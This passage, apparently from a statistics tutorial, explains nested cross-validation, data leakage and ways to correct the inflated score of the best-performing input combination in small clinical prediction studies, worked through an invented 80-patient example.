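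If the researchers also try three algorithms, they have 45 configurations and, with five inner folds, need to train 1,356 models. They choose the combination and the algorithm together by taking the pair with the highest inner score, so they do not need a third layer of cross-validation.

The results might look like this:

| Outer fold | Combination chosen | Its inner score | Score on the 16 patients set aside |
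|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans, notes | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Scans, notes | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Scans, laboratory values, notes | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Notes, gene expression | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Scans, notes | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Average | | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The researchers should publish the 0.70. The inner scores are each the best of 15, so they are useful only for choosing a combination. Each outer score is very imprecise on its own, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the 0.55 in the fourth fold is no reason to think that notes plus gene expression is a poor combination.

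Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds avoids comparing predictions from different models. If researchers instead pool the 80 out-of-sample predictions and calculate one AUC, 1,100 of the 1,375 pairs consist of patients from different folds, whose predictions come from different models and sometimes from different inputs. Tsamardinos and colleagues warn that pooling for the AUC requires all the predictions to be on the same scale. If one model's outputs tend to be higher than another's, many pairs end up in the wrong order for reasons unrelated to the patients.

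*Multiple-Kernel Support Vector Machine for Predicting Internet Gaming Disorder Using Multimodal Fusion* chose inputs in much the same way. It used five inner folds to set the weights for PET brain scans, EEG recordings and clinical data, and an outer loop that left out one person at a time. The choice of weights was therefore separate from the scoring. However, AUC compares pairs of people with and without the disorder, and a fold with one person contains no pairs, so the AUC had to be calculated from predictions pooled across the outer folds.

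### What the nested score describes

The 0.70 estimates how well a model performs, on average, when researchers take 64 such patients, cross-validate 15 combinations and keep the winner. It is not the score of scans plus notes. Tsamardinos and colleagues suggest treating the whole selection procedure as a single learning method that runs cross-validation internally. Nested cross-validation is then ordinary cross-validation of that method. If the procedure picks a poor combination in some fold, the outer score drops, as it should, because the researchers could make the same mistake with all 80 patients.

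Instead of picking the combination with the highest score, the recipe might pick the one with the fewest sources among those scoring within 0.02 of the top. The nested score remains valid for the recipe as long as the researchers fix this rule beforehand and apply it in every outer fold.

An and colleagues also ran nested cross-validation on the training part of the ten splits in which the test AUC had fallen furthest below the cross-validated one. The median nested score was 0.844 and the median test score was 0.675, so nesting barely closed the gap. This is weak evidence against nested cross-validation, because they picked these splits for their large gaps, which means that the test patients were unusually hard to classify. No method that uses only the training patients could have predicted which patients would land in the test set. Over all 1,000 splits, the test AUC averaged 0.799, and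 the nested scores from the ten splits were closer to that average than the test scores were.

### When the folds disagree, and how to make the final model

Selection produced three different combinations across the outer folds in the table, so 64 patients are too few to determine which is best. This doesn't invalidate the 0.70. The leading combinations may be about equally good, in which case the choice hardly matters, or one may be better but random variation often keeps it from scoring highest. The nested score reflects any performance lost through wrong choices, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

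Agreement between folds is weaker evidence than it looks because any two outer training sets share 48 of their 64 patients, and each patient influences the choice in four of the five folds. Counting how often each source was chosen can be more informative. In the table, the chosen combination included notes in all five folds and scans in four, while a random choice would include each source about half the time. There is therefore more support for the usefulness of notes than for the claim that scans plus notes is the best combination.

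Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, found the same instability among single features. They predicted which of 60 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, would die within six months; 16 did. They selected 25 MRI features in each of 15 outer folds. Tumour surface area was selected in 13 folds and tumour volume in ten, but most of the features selected in one fold were missing from the others.

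To make the final model, the researchers repeat steps 3 to 5 on all 80 patients, using new inner folds. This may produce a combination that was not selected in any outer fold. They still report a score of 0.70, because that is the estimate for the procedure that produced the model. If anything, 0.70 is slightly too low, because the final model is trained on 80 patients instead of 64.

Choosing the combination from the fold with the highest outer score would be a mistake, because the 0.87 in the fifth fold mostly reflects how easy those 16 patients were to predict.

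A less obvious mistake is to note that scans plus notes scored highest most often, run a new five-fold cross-validation of that combination alone, and publish the result. Data from all 80 patients went into choosing the combination, so none of them can provide an unbiased test of it. Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of a similar shortcut, in which many benchmark studies tuned an algorithm's settings on the first five of 100 random splits and then used the median settings for all 100. On a heart-disease dataset, the shortcut lowered one algorithm's estimated error rate from 16.7% to 15.7%.

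In a separate simulation, Cawley and Talbot found that the shortcut still made the algorithm look better than it was, even when the test data were entirely new. The median of five choices varies less than the single choice a real user would make, so the shortcut understates how often that choice is poor. It also benefited one algorithm significantly more than another on five of the 13 datasets, so a shortcut like this can change the ranking of algorithms as well as their scores. In a further experiment, the benefit was largest when the selection scores were noisiest.

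Demircioğlu obtained slightly better predictions by skipping the final selection and averaging the models from the outer folds. Averaging is less attractive when the aim is to reduce the number of tests. In the example above, the five models together use all four sources, so every new patient would need every test.

### Stratified and repeated splits

A purely random split could put two positives in one fold and nine in another. Stratified splitting prevents this by dividing the positives and negatives separately. Wilimitis and Walsh recommend it for all classification problems and consider it essential when one outcome is rare.

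Stratification also limits the number of folds. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise using as many folds as possible while keeping roughly the same mix of outcomes in each fold as in the whole dataset. With 25 positives, five folds get five each, but ten folds get only two or three. Leaving out one patient at a time is the extreme case. The left-out patient's class then makes up a smaller share of the training data, as probably happened in Varma and Simon's experiment. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a model that always predicts the more common outcome in its training data would score 0% accuracy, although it would be right half the time on new patients.

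Even with stratified folds, the nested score depends on how the 80 patients are randomly divided. Researchers can repeat the whole procedure with, for example, ten divisions and average the results, which requires fitting 3,800 models, plus 76 for the final one. As with ordinary cross-validation, repeating does not remove the chance variation in which 80 patients were sampled, so the 50 outer scores contain much less information than 50 separate studies would.

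The researchers should decide on the number of repeats beforehand and average the scores from all of them. If they publish only the division with the best score, they have selected the random seed as well as the input combination.

### How the separation breaks down

Nested cross-validation corrects only for the choices that it repeats, and researchers can easily leave out the choice of inputs. For example, they may run a separate nested cross-validation for each of 15 combinations, tune the algorithm's settings in the inner folds, and then report the combination with the highest outer score. Each score is fair for its own combination, but choosing the highest of the 15 inflates the reported result. With 80 patients and a correlation of 0.7, the expected inflation is about 0.06, the same as without nesting.

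A paper makes this mistake when it calculates a nested cross-validation score for every combination and quotes the highest in its abstract. Reporting all the scores is fine, but the combination with the highest score needs another score, from a nested cross-validation in which the inner folds also choose the combination.

Becker and colleagues nested only part of their comparison. Their inner loop chose the features and one of three algorithms, but it did not choose between clinical data, MRI features and both together, so each of these input sets has its own outer score. The AUC was 0.815 for MRI features and 0.705 for clinical data, but Becker and colleagues say that 16 deaths are too few to show that the MRI model is better. Choosing the input set with the best outer score would inflate that score slightly, since there are only three sets.

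Another common mistake is to use the test patients when preparing the data. Wilimitis and Walsh say that basic cleaning, such as converting data types, can happen before the split, but scaling, filling in missing values, selecting features and choosing a model belong inside the training part of each fold. As a rule of thumb, a step belongs inside if its effect on one patient's values, or on the list of features, depends on the other patients. This includes training a neural network on the study's patients to turn scans or notes into features.

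Filling in a missing laboratory value with the average of all 80 patients leaks only a little information. Selecting features on all cases, as in Vabalas and colleagues' experiment, inflates the score far more because it uses the outcomes. Becker and colleagues measured this effect by selecting features on all 60 patients instead of within each fold. For death within six months, the AUC rose in 12 of the 15 folds, with a median increase of 0.074. For death within a year, the AUCs of the models with MRI features were 14% to 27% too high.

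The leak inflated the score of every combination that included MRI features, but not that of the clinical model, which involved no feature selection. This kind of leak can therefore make an expensive source with many features look useful when it adds nothing. Typical signs of the leak are a methods section that describes feature selection before it mentions folds, and a single list of selected features for the whole study.

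The same patient can also end up on both sides of the split when a dataset has several scans, samples or hospital visits per person and the software divides the rows at random. The model can then recognise a patient instead of learning about the disease. Researchers avoid this by keeping all of a patient's data in the same fold. *Predicting High Blood Pressure Using DNA Methylome-Based Machine Learning Models* did this with the three samples from each participant, and *Multimodal MALDI imaging mass spectrometry for improved diagnosis of melanoma* did it with the many spots measured on each patient's tissue.

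The inner folds should also keep each patient's rows together. If only the outer folds do, the outer score is fair, but the inner scores are inflated for sources that identify individuals, such as scans and gene expression, and the procedure may choose worse combinations. The warning sign is a dataset with more rows than patients and no mention of how the researchers grouped the rows. The size of the effect varies. Wilimitis and Walsh found almost no difference between dividing by visit and dividing by patient, perhaps because few of their patients had several visits.

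Researchers can check for all of these faults by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the patients and rerunning the whole analysis each time, including feature selection and the final choice of which score to publish. Since shuffling removes any real connection between the inputs and the outcomes, the score chosen for publication should be an AUC of about 0.5 on average. If the average is 0.6, the analysis is leaking information or selecting scores that are high by chance.

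The check cannot detect what people do between runs. Suppose the nested score is 0.66, so the researchers drop gene expression from the list, add an algorithm and run everything again. If they stop when they like the result, they have used the outer scores to choose a version. With four equally good versions whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best nested score would be about 0.02 too high. With a held-out test set of 16 patients, the inflation would be about 0.05. Getting an uninflated score would then require new patients. Papers seldom show that this has happened, but a list with unexplained gaps, such as 11 of 15 possible combinations, is a reason to ask.

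### Confirming the result on new patients

A random part of the original dataset is a limited substitute for new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* objects to calling such a part "independent" because it comes from the same source as the training data. A stronger test uses patients recruited later or from another hospital.

Before scoring the new patients, the researchers have to finalize the combination of inputs, the trained model, the method for filling in missing values, and any cut-off for calling a patient positive. They then score the new patients without retraining or adjusting anything. If they adjust the model to these patients, they need another set of patients to test it.

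How many new patients they need depends on the question. Pavlou and colleagues give a formula for measuring an AUC with a chosen standard error s:

n = [θ − θ² − 2T(Φ⁻¹(θ), 1/√3)] / [p(1−p)s²]

θ is the expected AUC, p is the share of positives, and T is Owen's T function, which statistical software can calculate. The table gives the numbers of positives that they found by simulation for a standard error of 0.025, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.05. The total number of patients is in brackets.

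| True AUC | 30% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 173 (577) | 136 (1,360) |
| 0.72 | 144 (480) | 112 (1,120) |
| 0.80 | 110 (367) | 86 (860) |
| 0.85 | 81 (270) | 62 (620) |

A weaker model needs more patients, so an inflated estimate leads to a study that is too small. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, therefore advise starting from a score already corrected for optimism. Suppose the winning combination had a cross-validated AUC of 0.76 in the final selection on all 80 patients. The formula gives 415 new patients with that value, but 497, including 155 positives, with the nested score of 0.70.

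A small confirmation study can show that a model is better than chance without detecting a large inflation in its original score. To show with 80% power that a model with a true AUC of 0.70 is better than chance, the researchers need only about 56 new patients, according to another of Pavlou and colleagues' formulas for a one-sided test. To show that the AUC is lower than the 0.76 they first observed, they need about 475.

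Confirming that an extra source is worth having often takes even more patients, because it requires comparing two fixed models on the same patients, for example scans plus notes against notes alone. If both AUCs have standard error s and their errors have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is s√(2(1−r)). In the invented study, with s = 0.066 and r = 0.7, it is 0.051. For 80% power in a two-sided test, the true gain has to be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With the same mix of outcomes, detecting a gain of 0.10 therefore takes about 165 new patients, a gain of 0.05 about 660, and a gain of 0.02 more than 4,000.

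*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates the sample sizes needed to detect a gain over a simpler model with an AUC of 0.80, given equal numbers of positives and negatives. When the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.8, detecting a gain of 0.10 required 36 patients in each group, and detecting a gain of 0.02 required 909. With a correlation of 0.3, the numbers were about three times as large. Comparing similar models takes fewer patients because the models share most of their errors. For designs that do not fit the formulas, the tutorial *Ready to ROC?* explains how to find the sample size by simulation.

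Researchers may need more patients than this for two reasons. If doctors will act on the predicted risks, the researchers should also check that the risks are accurate, for instance that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out positive. In Riley and colleagues' example of a model for patients admitted with covid-19, estimating the AUC with a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide required 347 patients, but checking the predicted risks adequately required 949. The model also cannot score patients who lack one of its inputs. If a fifth of new patients have no scan, the researchers have to recruit 600 patients to get 480 the model can score.

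### Why the score may still fall

Suppose the fixed model gets an AUC of 0.63 on 497 new patients, 0.13 lower than the winning combination's 0.76. The nested score was 0.70, so selection probably accounts for only about 0.06 of that drop, and the remaining 0.07 needs another explanation.

If the model scores lower on new patients, the drop may be due to chance. The nested score comes from only 80 patients and has a standard error of at least 0.066, so the original patients may have been easier to rank than most. The new population may also differ. If a hospital treats only severe cases, its patients resemble one another more, and the same model will separate them less well. Treatments can also change after a model is tested. Riley and colleagues use the example of a covid-19 model, developed by another team, that had an AUC of 0.77 in more than 8,000 patients. They still consider a new validation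 necessary because vaccines arrived afterwards.

Differences in measurement can have the same effect. If a laboratory processed most samples from responders in one batch and most samples from non-responders in another, a model can learn to recognise the batch. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* describes this problem in a study that used nested cross-validation. Nesting does not prevent it, because both batches appear in every training and test fold. The problem shows up only when the model is tested on samples from new batches.

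Researchers can narrow down why the winner's score fell by fixing the models for all 15 combinations beforehand and scoring them all on the new patients. Selection inflates the winner's score but not the average of all 15. If the winner's score falls by 0.13 and the average hardly changes, selection is the likely cause. If all 15 scores fall by similar amounts, the population, the measurements or a lucky original sample are more plausible causes. New patients from the original hospital help to tell these apart, since they differ less from the first 80 than patients elsewhere do. The researchers should not use the new scores to pick a different winner, because that would start the selection problem again.

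## Correcting the best score without training more models

Nested cross-validation requires training 380 extra models in the invented study, which is not always possible. The models may be large neural networks, or the study may be over and only its saved predictions remain. Several methods instead use existing ordinary cross-validation results to estimate the inflation and adjust the best score. Some need the predictions for every patient, while others need only each combination's score in each fold, or a single score per combination.

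### Resampling the table of predictions

Tsamardinos and colleagues call their method bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation. The bootstrap is a general technique that imitates collecting new samples by drawing cases at random, with replacement, from the sample at hand. Used directly, it would mean drawing 80 patients, rerunning the whole comparison on them, and testing the winner on the patients not drawn. A thousand draws would take about 76,000 models. The shortcut is to resample the finished predictions, so that the computer repeats only the choice of the winner, which is the step that causes the inflation:

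1. Make a table with a row for each patient and a column for each configuration, and enter the out-of-sample predictions.
2. Draw 80 rows at random with replacement. Some patients come up several times, and about 29 do not come up at all.
3. Score every configuration on the drawn rows and choose the highest.
4. Score that configuration on the patients left out of the draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

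The average is the corrected score. The researchers still use the combination that scored best across all 80 patients, and they train the final model as before.

A toy example with ten patients and three combinations shows one draw. In the table, 1 means the model predicted the patient's outcome correctly. The last column shows how many times each patient was drawn when the draw was 3, 8, 1, 7, 3, 10, 8, 4, 1, 2.

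| Patient | Scans, notes | Laboratory values, notes | Gene expression, notes | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% | |

On all ten patients, scans plus notes wins with 80%. In the draw, patient 3 counts twice, so scans plus notes gets eight out of ten. Gene expression plus notes also gets eight. Laboratory values plus notes wins the draw with nine, because its only mistake there is on patient 2. It is right about only one of the three patients left out (5, 6 and 9), so the draw contributes a score of 33%.

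If ties go to the leftmost column, scans plus notes wins about 71% of all possible draws, and the average score on the left-out patients is about two-thirds, lower than any of the three raw accuracies. The score is this low because a combination tends to win a draw when its mistakes are left out, and those mistakes then lower its score on the left-out patients. In a sample where one combination is far ahead, it wins nearly every draw and the correction is close to zero. Over many samples of equally good combinations, the large and small corrections balance out, and the corrected score is right on average.

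When the combinations differ in true performance, the corrected score tends to be slightly too low. A draw of 80 contains only about 51 different patients, so choosing the combination on a draw gives a worse one more often than choosing it on the full sample does.

### Using the bootstrap correction in practice

In every draw, the computer has to apply the researchers' actual selection rule, including any preference for fewer sources. The method works for any performance measure, but it pools predictions from different folds, which brings back the problem of scale for the AUC. In preliminary experiments, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that pooling predictions gave similar results to averaging over folds.

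Repeating cross-validation with several divisions into folds gives each patient several predictions per combination. These have to stay together in the draw, because a patient who is hard to predict in one division is usually hard to predict in the others. Predictions from several scans of the same patient also have to stay together.

The table should also have no gaps. If a combination has predictions for only 15 patients, a draw leaves out five or six of them on average, which is far too few for an AUC. The bootstrap therefore works best for comparisons on the common case set.

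*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster version that resamples whole folds. It needs only each configuration's score in each fold and avoids the problem of scale. With five folds, however, there are only 126 different draws, and about 4% of the time a draw includes all five folds, leaving none for scoring. Speed hardly matters with 15 combinations and 80 patients, so resampling patients is better if their predictions are available.

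### Tests against nested cross-validation

Tsamardinos and colleagues first tested the correction on 98,000 simulated tables, with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The uncorrected accuracy of the best configuration was up to 17 percentage points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost exactly right on average. The bootstrap estimate was 1.3 points lower than the nested one on average, and the largest gap was 3.4 points, with 20 cases. According to the paper's abstract, the bootstrap is less biased than nested cross-validation, but in these simulations it was more biased.

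They then drew 1,060 small samples from nine real datasets and compared 610 configurations on each, using 70% of each original dataset to measure the selected configuration's true AUC. The bootstrap estimate was usually a little low, but it was too high on one dataset with samples of 40 and on another with samples of 60 to 100. Nested cross-validation also gave AUCs about 0.03 too high on two datasets with samples of 40. Neither method is exact at the sample size of the invented study, but the two differ by much less than the inflation they both remove.

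The computing time saved by the correction can be used to choose a better model. Repeating cross-validation ten times with different folds takes about as much computing time as one nested cross-validation with ten folds. On samples of at least 40 cases, repeated cross-validation chose better models than nested cross-validation on seven of the nine datasets, with mixed results on the other two, and its corrected scores were about as accurate. In the invented study, ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation require training 750 models.

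The paper also proposes dropping weak configurations early, which saves even more time but suits small studies poorly. After each fold, every configuration that is almost certainly worse than the current best, according to the bootstrap, is dropped. With 500 cases, this typically cut the number of models trained by a factor of two to five with almost no loss of performance. With 100 cases or fewer, it dropped most configurations after one or two folds, and in the worst case the chosen model's performance fell by 9%. The paper recommends waiting for at least 50 out-of-sample predictions before dropping any configuration, which in the invented study means finishing four of the five folds.

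### Comparing the winner with the best in each fold

An older correction needs only fold scores. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small dataset with its own winner. They measure how far the overall winner falls short of the best configuration in each fold, and use the average shortfall as an estimate of the inflation. For scores where higher is better, the formula is

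corrected score = A − (1/K) Σ (bₖ − aₖ)

where K is the number of folds, aₖ is the overall winner's score in fold k, bₖ is the best score of any configuration in that fold, and A is the average of the aₖ. In the invented study, the results might be:

| Fold | Scans, notes (overall winner) | Best of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
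| 5 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The average shortfall is 0.08, so the corrected AUC is 0.68.

In a gene-expression example with 64 training samples, the lowest cross-validated error was 4.7%. The correction added 2.7 points, raising the estimate to 7.4%. The error on 64 test samples was 8%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

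However, the correction depends on the number of folds, K. If all the combinations are equally good and their errors are normal, the best score in a fold is inflated √K times as much as the best overall score, because a fold contains only 1/K of the patients and its standard error is therefore √K times as large. The overall winner's fold scores already contain the overall inflation on average, so the expected correction is √K − 1 times that inflation. This is the right size for four folds, 24% too large for five and more than twice the right size for ten.

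Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations roughly fit this pattern. They used 40 cases of pure noise, so the true error was 50%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, had a lowest error of 43.0%. Its corrected error was 57.7% with ten folds and 52.4% with five. The rule is only approximate with so few cases per fold, and for a shrunken centroids classifier the corrected error with ten folds was 51.1%.

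Very small folds cause another problem. If each fold holds one patient and researchers measure accuracy, then for each patient at least one configuration is probably right. The correction then doubles the winner's error rate, and Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that an error of 70% would become 140%. The correction can at most double the error rate, which may be why it was too weak in their simulations with 20 and 40 cases. It was too strong with 500 or more, and they advise against using it.

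Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, corrects the scaling. For each fold, Guan compares the best configuration's score in that fold with its average score in the other folds. The average difference estimates the inflation within a fold, and dividing it by √K, where K is the number of folds, gives the inflation of the full score. In a simulation with 100 cases, five folds and 2,000 features, the lowest error was 35.9%, the corrected error 40.6% and the true error 40.8%. With only ten features, all informative, the lowest error was 7.1% and the true error 9.0%, but the correction overshot, giving 9.9%.

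### Estimating the inflation from the scores alone

A published table often gives one score per combination and nothing else. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, ask how high the best of N equally good models would be expected to score, given how widely the scores are spread. They take the model with the median score as a baseline, and estimate the standard deviation σ from the scores above it:

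σ² = (2/N) Σ (score − median)²

They use only the upper half because the distribution can be lopsided and the maximum comes from that side. The expected lead of the best score over the baseline is then Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5/N) × σ. For 15 models the multiplier is 1.83, slightly above the exact value of 1.74.

Suppose the median AUC in the invented study is 0.70 and the seven scores above it are 0.71, 0.72, 0.72, 0.73, 0.73, 0.75 and 0.76. The squared distances from the median add up to 0.0088, so σ = √(2 × 0.0088/15) = 0.034. The expected lead is 1.83 × 0.034 = 0.063. The actual lead is 0.06, which is no more than luck would produce among equally good combinations. Subtracting 0.063 from the best score gives about 0.70.

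This calculation adapts McLatchie and Vehtari's method, which they developed for differences in log score, a measure of how much probability a model assigned to what happened. They subtract a correction only in forward search, where researchers add one input at a time, and they multiply the expected lead by 1.5. The factor allows for a negative correlation between cross-validated scores and true performance, but they based its size on a single published example and call the choice heuristic. Applying the factor here would give a corrected AUC of 0.67, but it has no clear justification for a one-off comparison of AUCs.

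The method formally assumes that errors are independent across input combinations, which they are not. This matters less than true differences between combinations, because shared errors don't widen the spread of the scores. True differences do widen it, and the formula treats them as noise.

A threshold is meant to prevent this. McLatchie and Vehtari make no correction if the leader is ahead by more than the expected amount. The result can therefore change abruptly. If the leader in the example had scored 0.77 instead of 0.76, its lead of 0.07 would have exceeded the expected 0.067, and the corrected AUC would have jumped from 0.70 to 0.77. McLatchie and Vehtari acknowledge that the rule may be too rigid and suggest a gradual one as future work.

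In their simulations without signal, the expected lead closely matched the best scores. In forward search with 100 predictors, the correction was somewhat too small with 100 cases and better with 200 or 400. They also provide a check for extreme scores that make the normal approximation unsafe. The check needs at least ten models, and if it fails, they recommend the bootstrap or nested cross-validation.

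### Near-ties and clear winners

The right amount to subtract depends on true differences that researchers don't know. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied the consequences for randomized experiments, such as tests of two versions of a website. They simulated experiments with 20 to 100 people divided between two treatments, chose the treatment with the better average, and compared nine ways of estimating its true value or an interval for it.

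When the treatments were equally good, the uncorrected average was clearly too high. Cross-fitting was almost unbiased. It chooses the winner on one half of the people and scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

Some bootstrap corrections were too large when scores were nearly tied, making the winner look worse than it was. The clearest case was a bootstrap that draws fewer people than the experiment contains. With 100 people, one version drew only seven at a time, and averages of so few people are so noisy that the correction was much too large. Drawing 79 at a time worked better, but Berman and colleagues note that no theory gives the best number for a particular experiment.

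When one treatment was better by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected average was often the most accurate, because selection had caused almost no inflation and the corrections mostly added noise. For intermediate differences, cross-fitting and the bootstrap did well at being right on average, while shrinkage or no correction did well at keeping the typical error small. In simulations based on real website tests, with up to ten versions, cross-fitting was the least biased and shrinkage had the smallest typical error.

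The cut-off of 0.8 does not apply to input combinations, because they share the same patients, while the treatments in these experiments had separate groups of people. Berman and colleagues also did not test scoring each draw's winner on left-out cases. Their bootstrap compares the winner's score in the draw with its score in the full sample. Cross-fitting is closer to the method of Tsamardinos and colleagues, since both score the winner on people whose data were not used to choose it.

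Tibshirani and Tibshirani's correction can also overcorrect slightly when there is plenty of data. In one of their simulations with 400 cases, the lowest cross-validated error of a support vector machine was 25.7% and its true error was 26.0%. The correction, which can never be negative, raised the estimate to 27.9%.

The least biased estimate is not always the most accurate. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested corrections on language-model leaderboards where the true scores were known. The top model's score was about 1.4 percentage points too high on average. Choosing the top model on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half reduced this bias to 0.06 points, and a bootstrap with smaller draws reduced it to 0.21. But the typical error was 1.64 points with halves and 1.55 with the bootstrap, both larger than the original inflation, because neither correction removes the luck of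 which questions the test contained. Likewise, no correction in the invented study removes the luck that all 15 scores share.

### Which correction to use

The table compares the methods for a comparison of 15 combinations in five folds.

| Method | Results needed | Extra models | Average remaining error | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of predictions | Every patient's prediction from every combination | 0 | Slightly too low | Few positives among the left-out patients |
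| Winner against the best in each fold | Every combination's score in every fold | 0 | Too low, more so with more folds | Small folds |
| Fold winners against other folds, divided by √K | Every combination's score in every fold | 0 | Small in near-ties, too low with a clear leader | Small folds |
| Spread of the scores | One score per combination | 0 | Depends on the true differences | A jump at the threshold |
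| Nested cross-validation | The original data | 380 | Close to zero | Small outer folds |

The bootstrap is the best of the four corrections for researchers who have kept their predictions, because it has the strongest evidence and adapts automatically when one combination is clearly ahead. Researchers who have only fold scores can use Guan's version of the fold comparison. The spread of the scores is mainly useful to readers, who can use it to check in a few minutes whether the best combination in someone else's table stands out.

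### What no correction can do

A correction can account only for the configurations in the table. Suppose researchers tried three algorithms with each of the 15 combinations but saved the results of only one algorithm, chosen because it did best. If all 45 configurations were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the winning score would be about 0.08 too high, but a correction based on 15 columns would estimate the excess at 0.063. No calculation can recover the difference from the saved results. A related problem arises when researchers use the first scores to decide what to try next. Paraschakis and colleagues say that the bootstrap correction is valid only for a list of configurations fixed in advance, and that it is unclear how much bias a search guided by earlier results introduces.

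None of the corrections removes leakage either. If the researchers selected genes using all 80 patients, resampling the predictions only reproduces the error. They have to fix the analysis and train the models again.

Finally, subtracting the inflation does not improve the choice. In the earlier example, where scans plus notes won by luck, a perfect correction would lower the published AUC from 0.81 to 0.75, but future patients would still get the worse model. Holding back data to get a fair score can even make the choice worse. By Berman and colleagues' formula, with 20 people per treatment and a true difference of half a standard deviation, choosing with everyone's data gives an average outcome 0.03 standard deviations worse than always picking the better treatment. Choosing with data from half of them makes it 0.07 worse. A correction based on saved predictions at least lets the researchers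 use all their patients to choose.

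## Confidence intervals and significance tests after choosing the best

Suppose scans plus notes wins the invented comparison with an AUC of 0.78. The corrections in the previous section estimate how far to lower that score, but not how uncertain it is. Papers usually report that uncertainty as a confidence interval or a lower bound. A one-sided 95% lower bound is calculated to fall below the true performance in 95% of studies. It equals the score minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.67 with the invented study's standard error of 0.066.

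The 95% applies only to a combination that the researchers chose in advance. For any one combination, there is a 5% chance that the score overestimates the true value by more than 1.645 standard errors, which makes the lower bound too high. But the best-scoring of the 15 combinations tends to have one of the largest overestimates. If all 15 are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's bound is below the true value only when none of the 15 errors is that large, which happens in 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, of studies. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the bound is below the true value in about 78% of studies.

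An inflated AUC can also make the standard error too small, so the confidence interval is too narrow as well as too high. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.060 for the winner's observed AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.066 for a true AUC of 0.70.

The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of candidates. Each of the 15 lower bounds may then be too high in only 0.33% of studies, so it must sit 2.71 standard errors below the observed score instead of 1.645. This lowers the winner's bound to about 0.60. The chance that any of the 15 bounds is too high is at most 5%, so the chance that the winner's bound is too high is also at most 5%, no matter how the researchers chose the winner.

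The Bonferroni correction is valid for any pattern of correlation, but it is stricter than necessary when the errors are positively correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, a margin of 2.42 standard errors is enough, and the bound is 0.62. The difference from the Bonferroni bound is small compared with the drop from 0.67.

### Why the spread across splits is not a standard error

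All these bounds need a standard error, which many papers calculate incorrectly. They repeat cross-validation with many random splits and divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of splits. This would be correct if every split used new patients, but in the invented study every split uses the same 80 patients.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, set out the variance of an average over K random splits, using an earlier result by Nadeau and Bengio:

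variance = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

Here σ² is the variance of the score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset. With more splits, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second grows towards τ. The remaining uncertainty comes from having only these patients, so more splits cannot remove it.

Nadeau and Bengio suggested approximating τ as σ² times the share of cases in the test part. In the invented study, the test part has 16 patients, or 20% of the data, and a single score has a standard error of about 0.15. The table compares the standard error from this approximation with the one from the usual calculation.

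| Random splits | Standard deviation divided by √K | Approximate true standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.068 |

With 1,000 splits, the researchers could report an AUC of 0.78 ± 0.004, although a new sample of 80 patients might easily change it by 0.07. The approximation implies that error bars from 50 splits are 0.27 times as wide as they should be. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) found a factor of 0.26 in simulations with the same number of splits and test share. Leaving out one case at a time still gave a factor of 0.73, even though it tests each case only once.

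Repeating cross-validation is still worthwhile, and Eve and colleagues found that it helps more than the approximation implies. On real data, using 20 splits reduced testing noise as much as using a test set up to about 11 times larger, whereas the approximation predicts about four times.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, call these two kinds of uncertainty split noise and sampling variance. Standard formulas for the AUC omit the sampling variance that comes from the training cases, so the bounds of 0.67 and 0.60 are probably still somewhat optimistic for cross-validated scores.

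Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, estimate a better standard error with a form of nested cross-validation. The method takes a lot of computation, and they needed about 200 random splits before the estimate stabilized.

### Testing the whole search on scrambled outcomes

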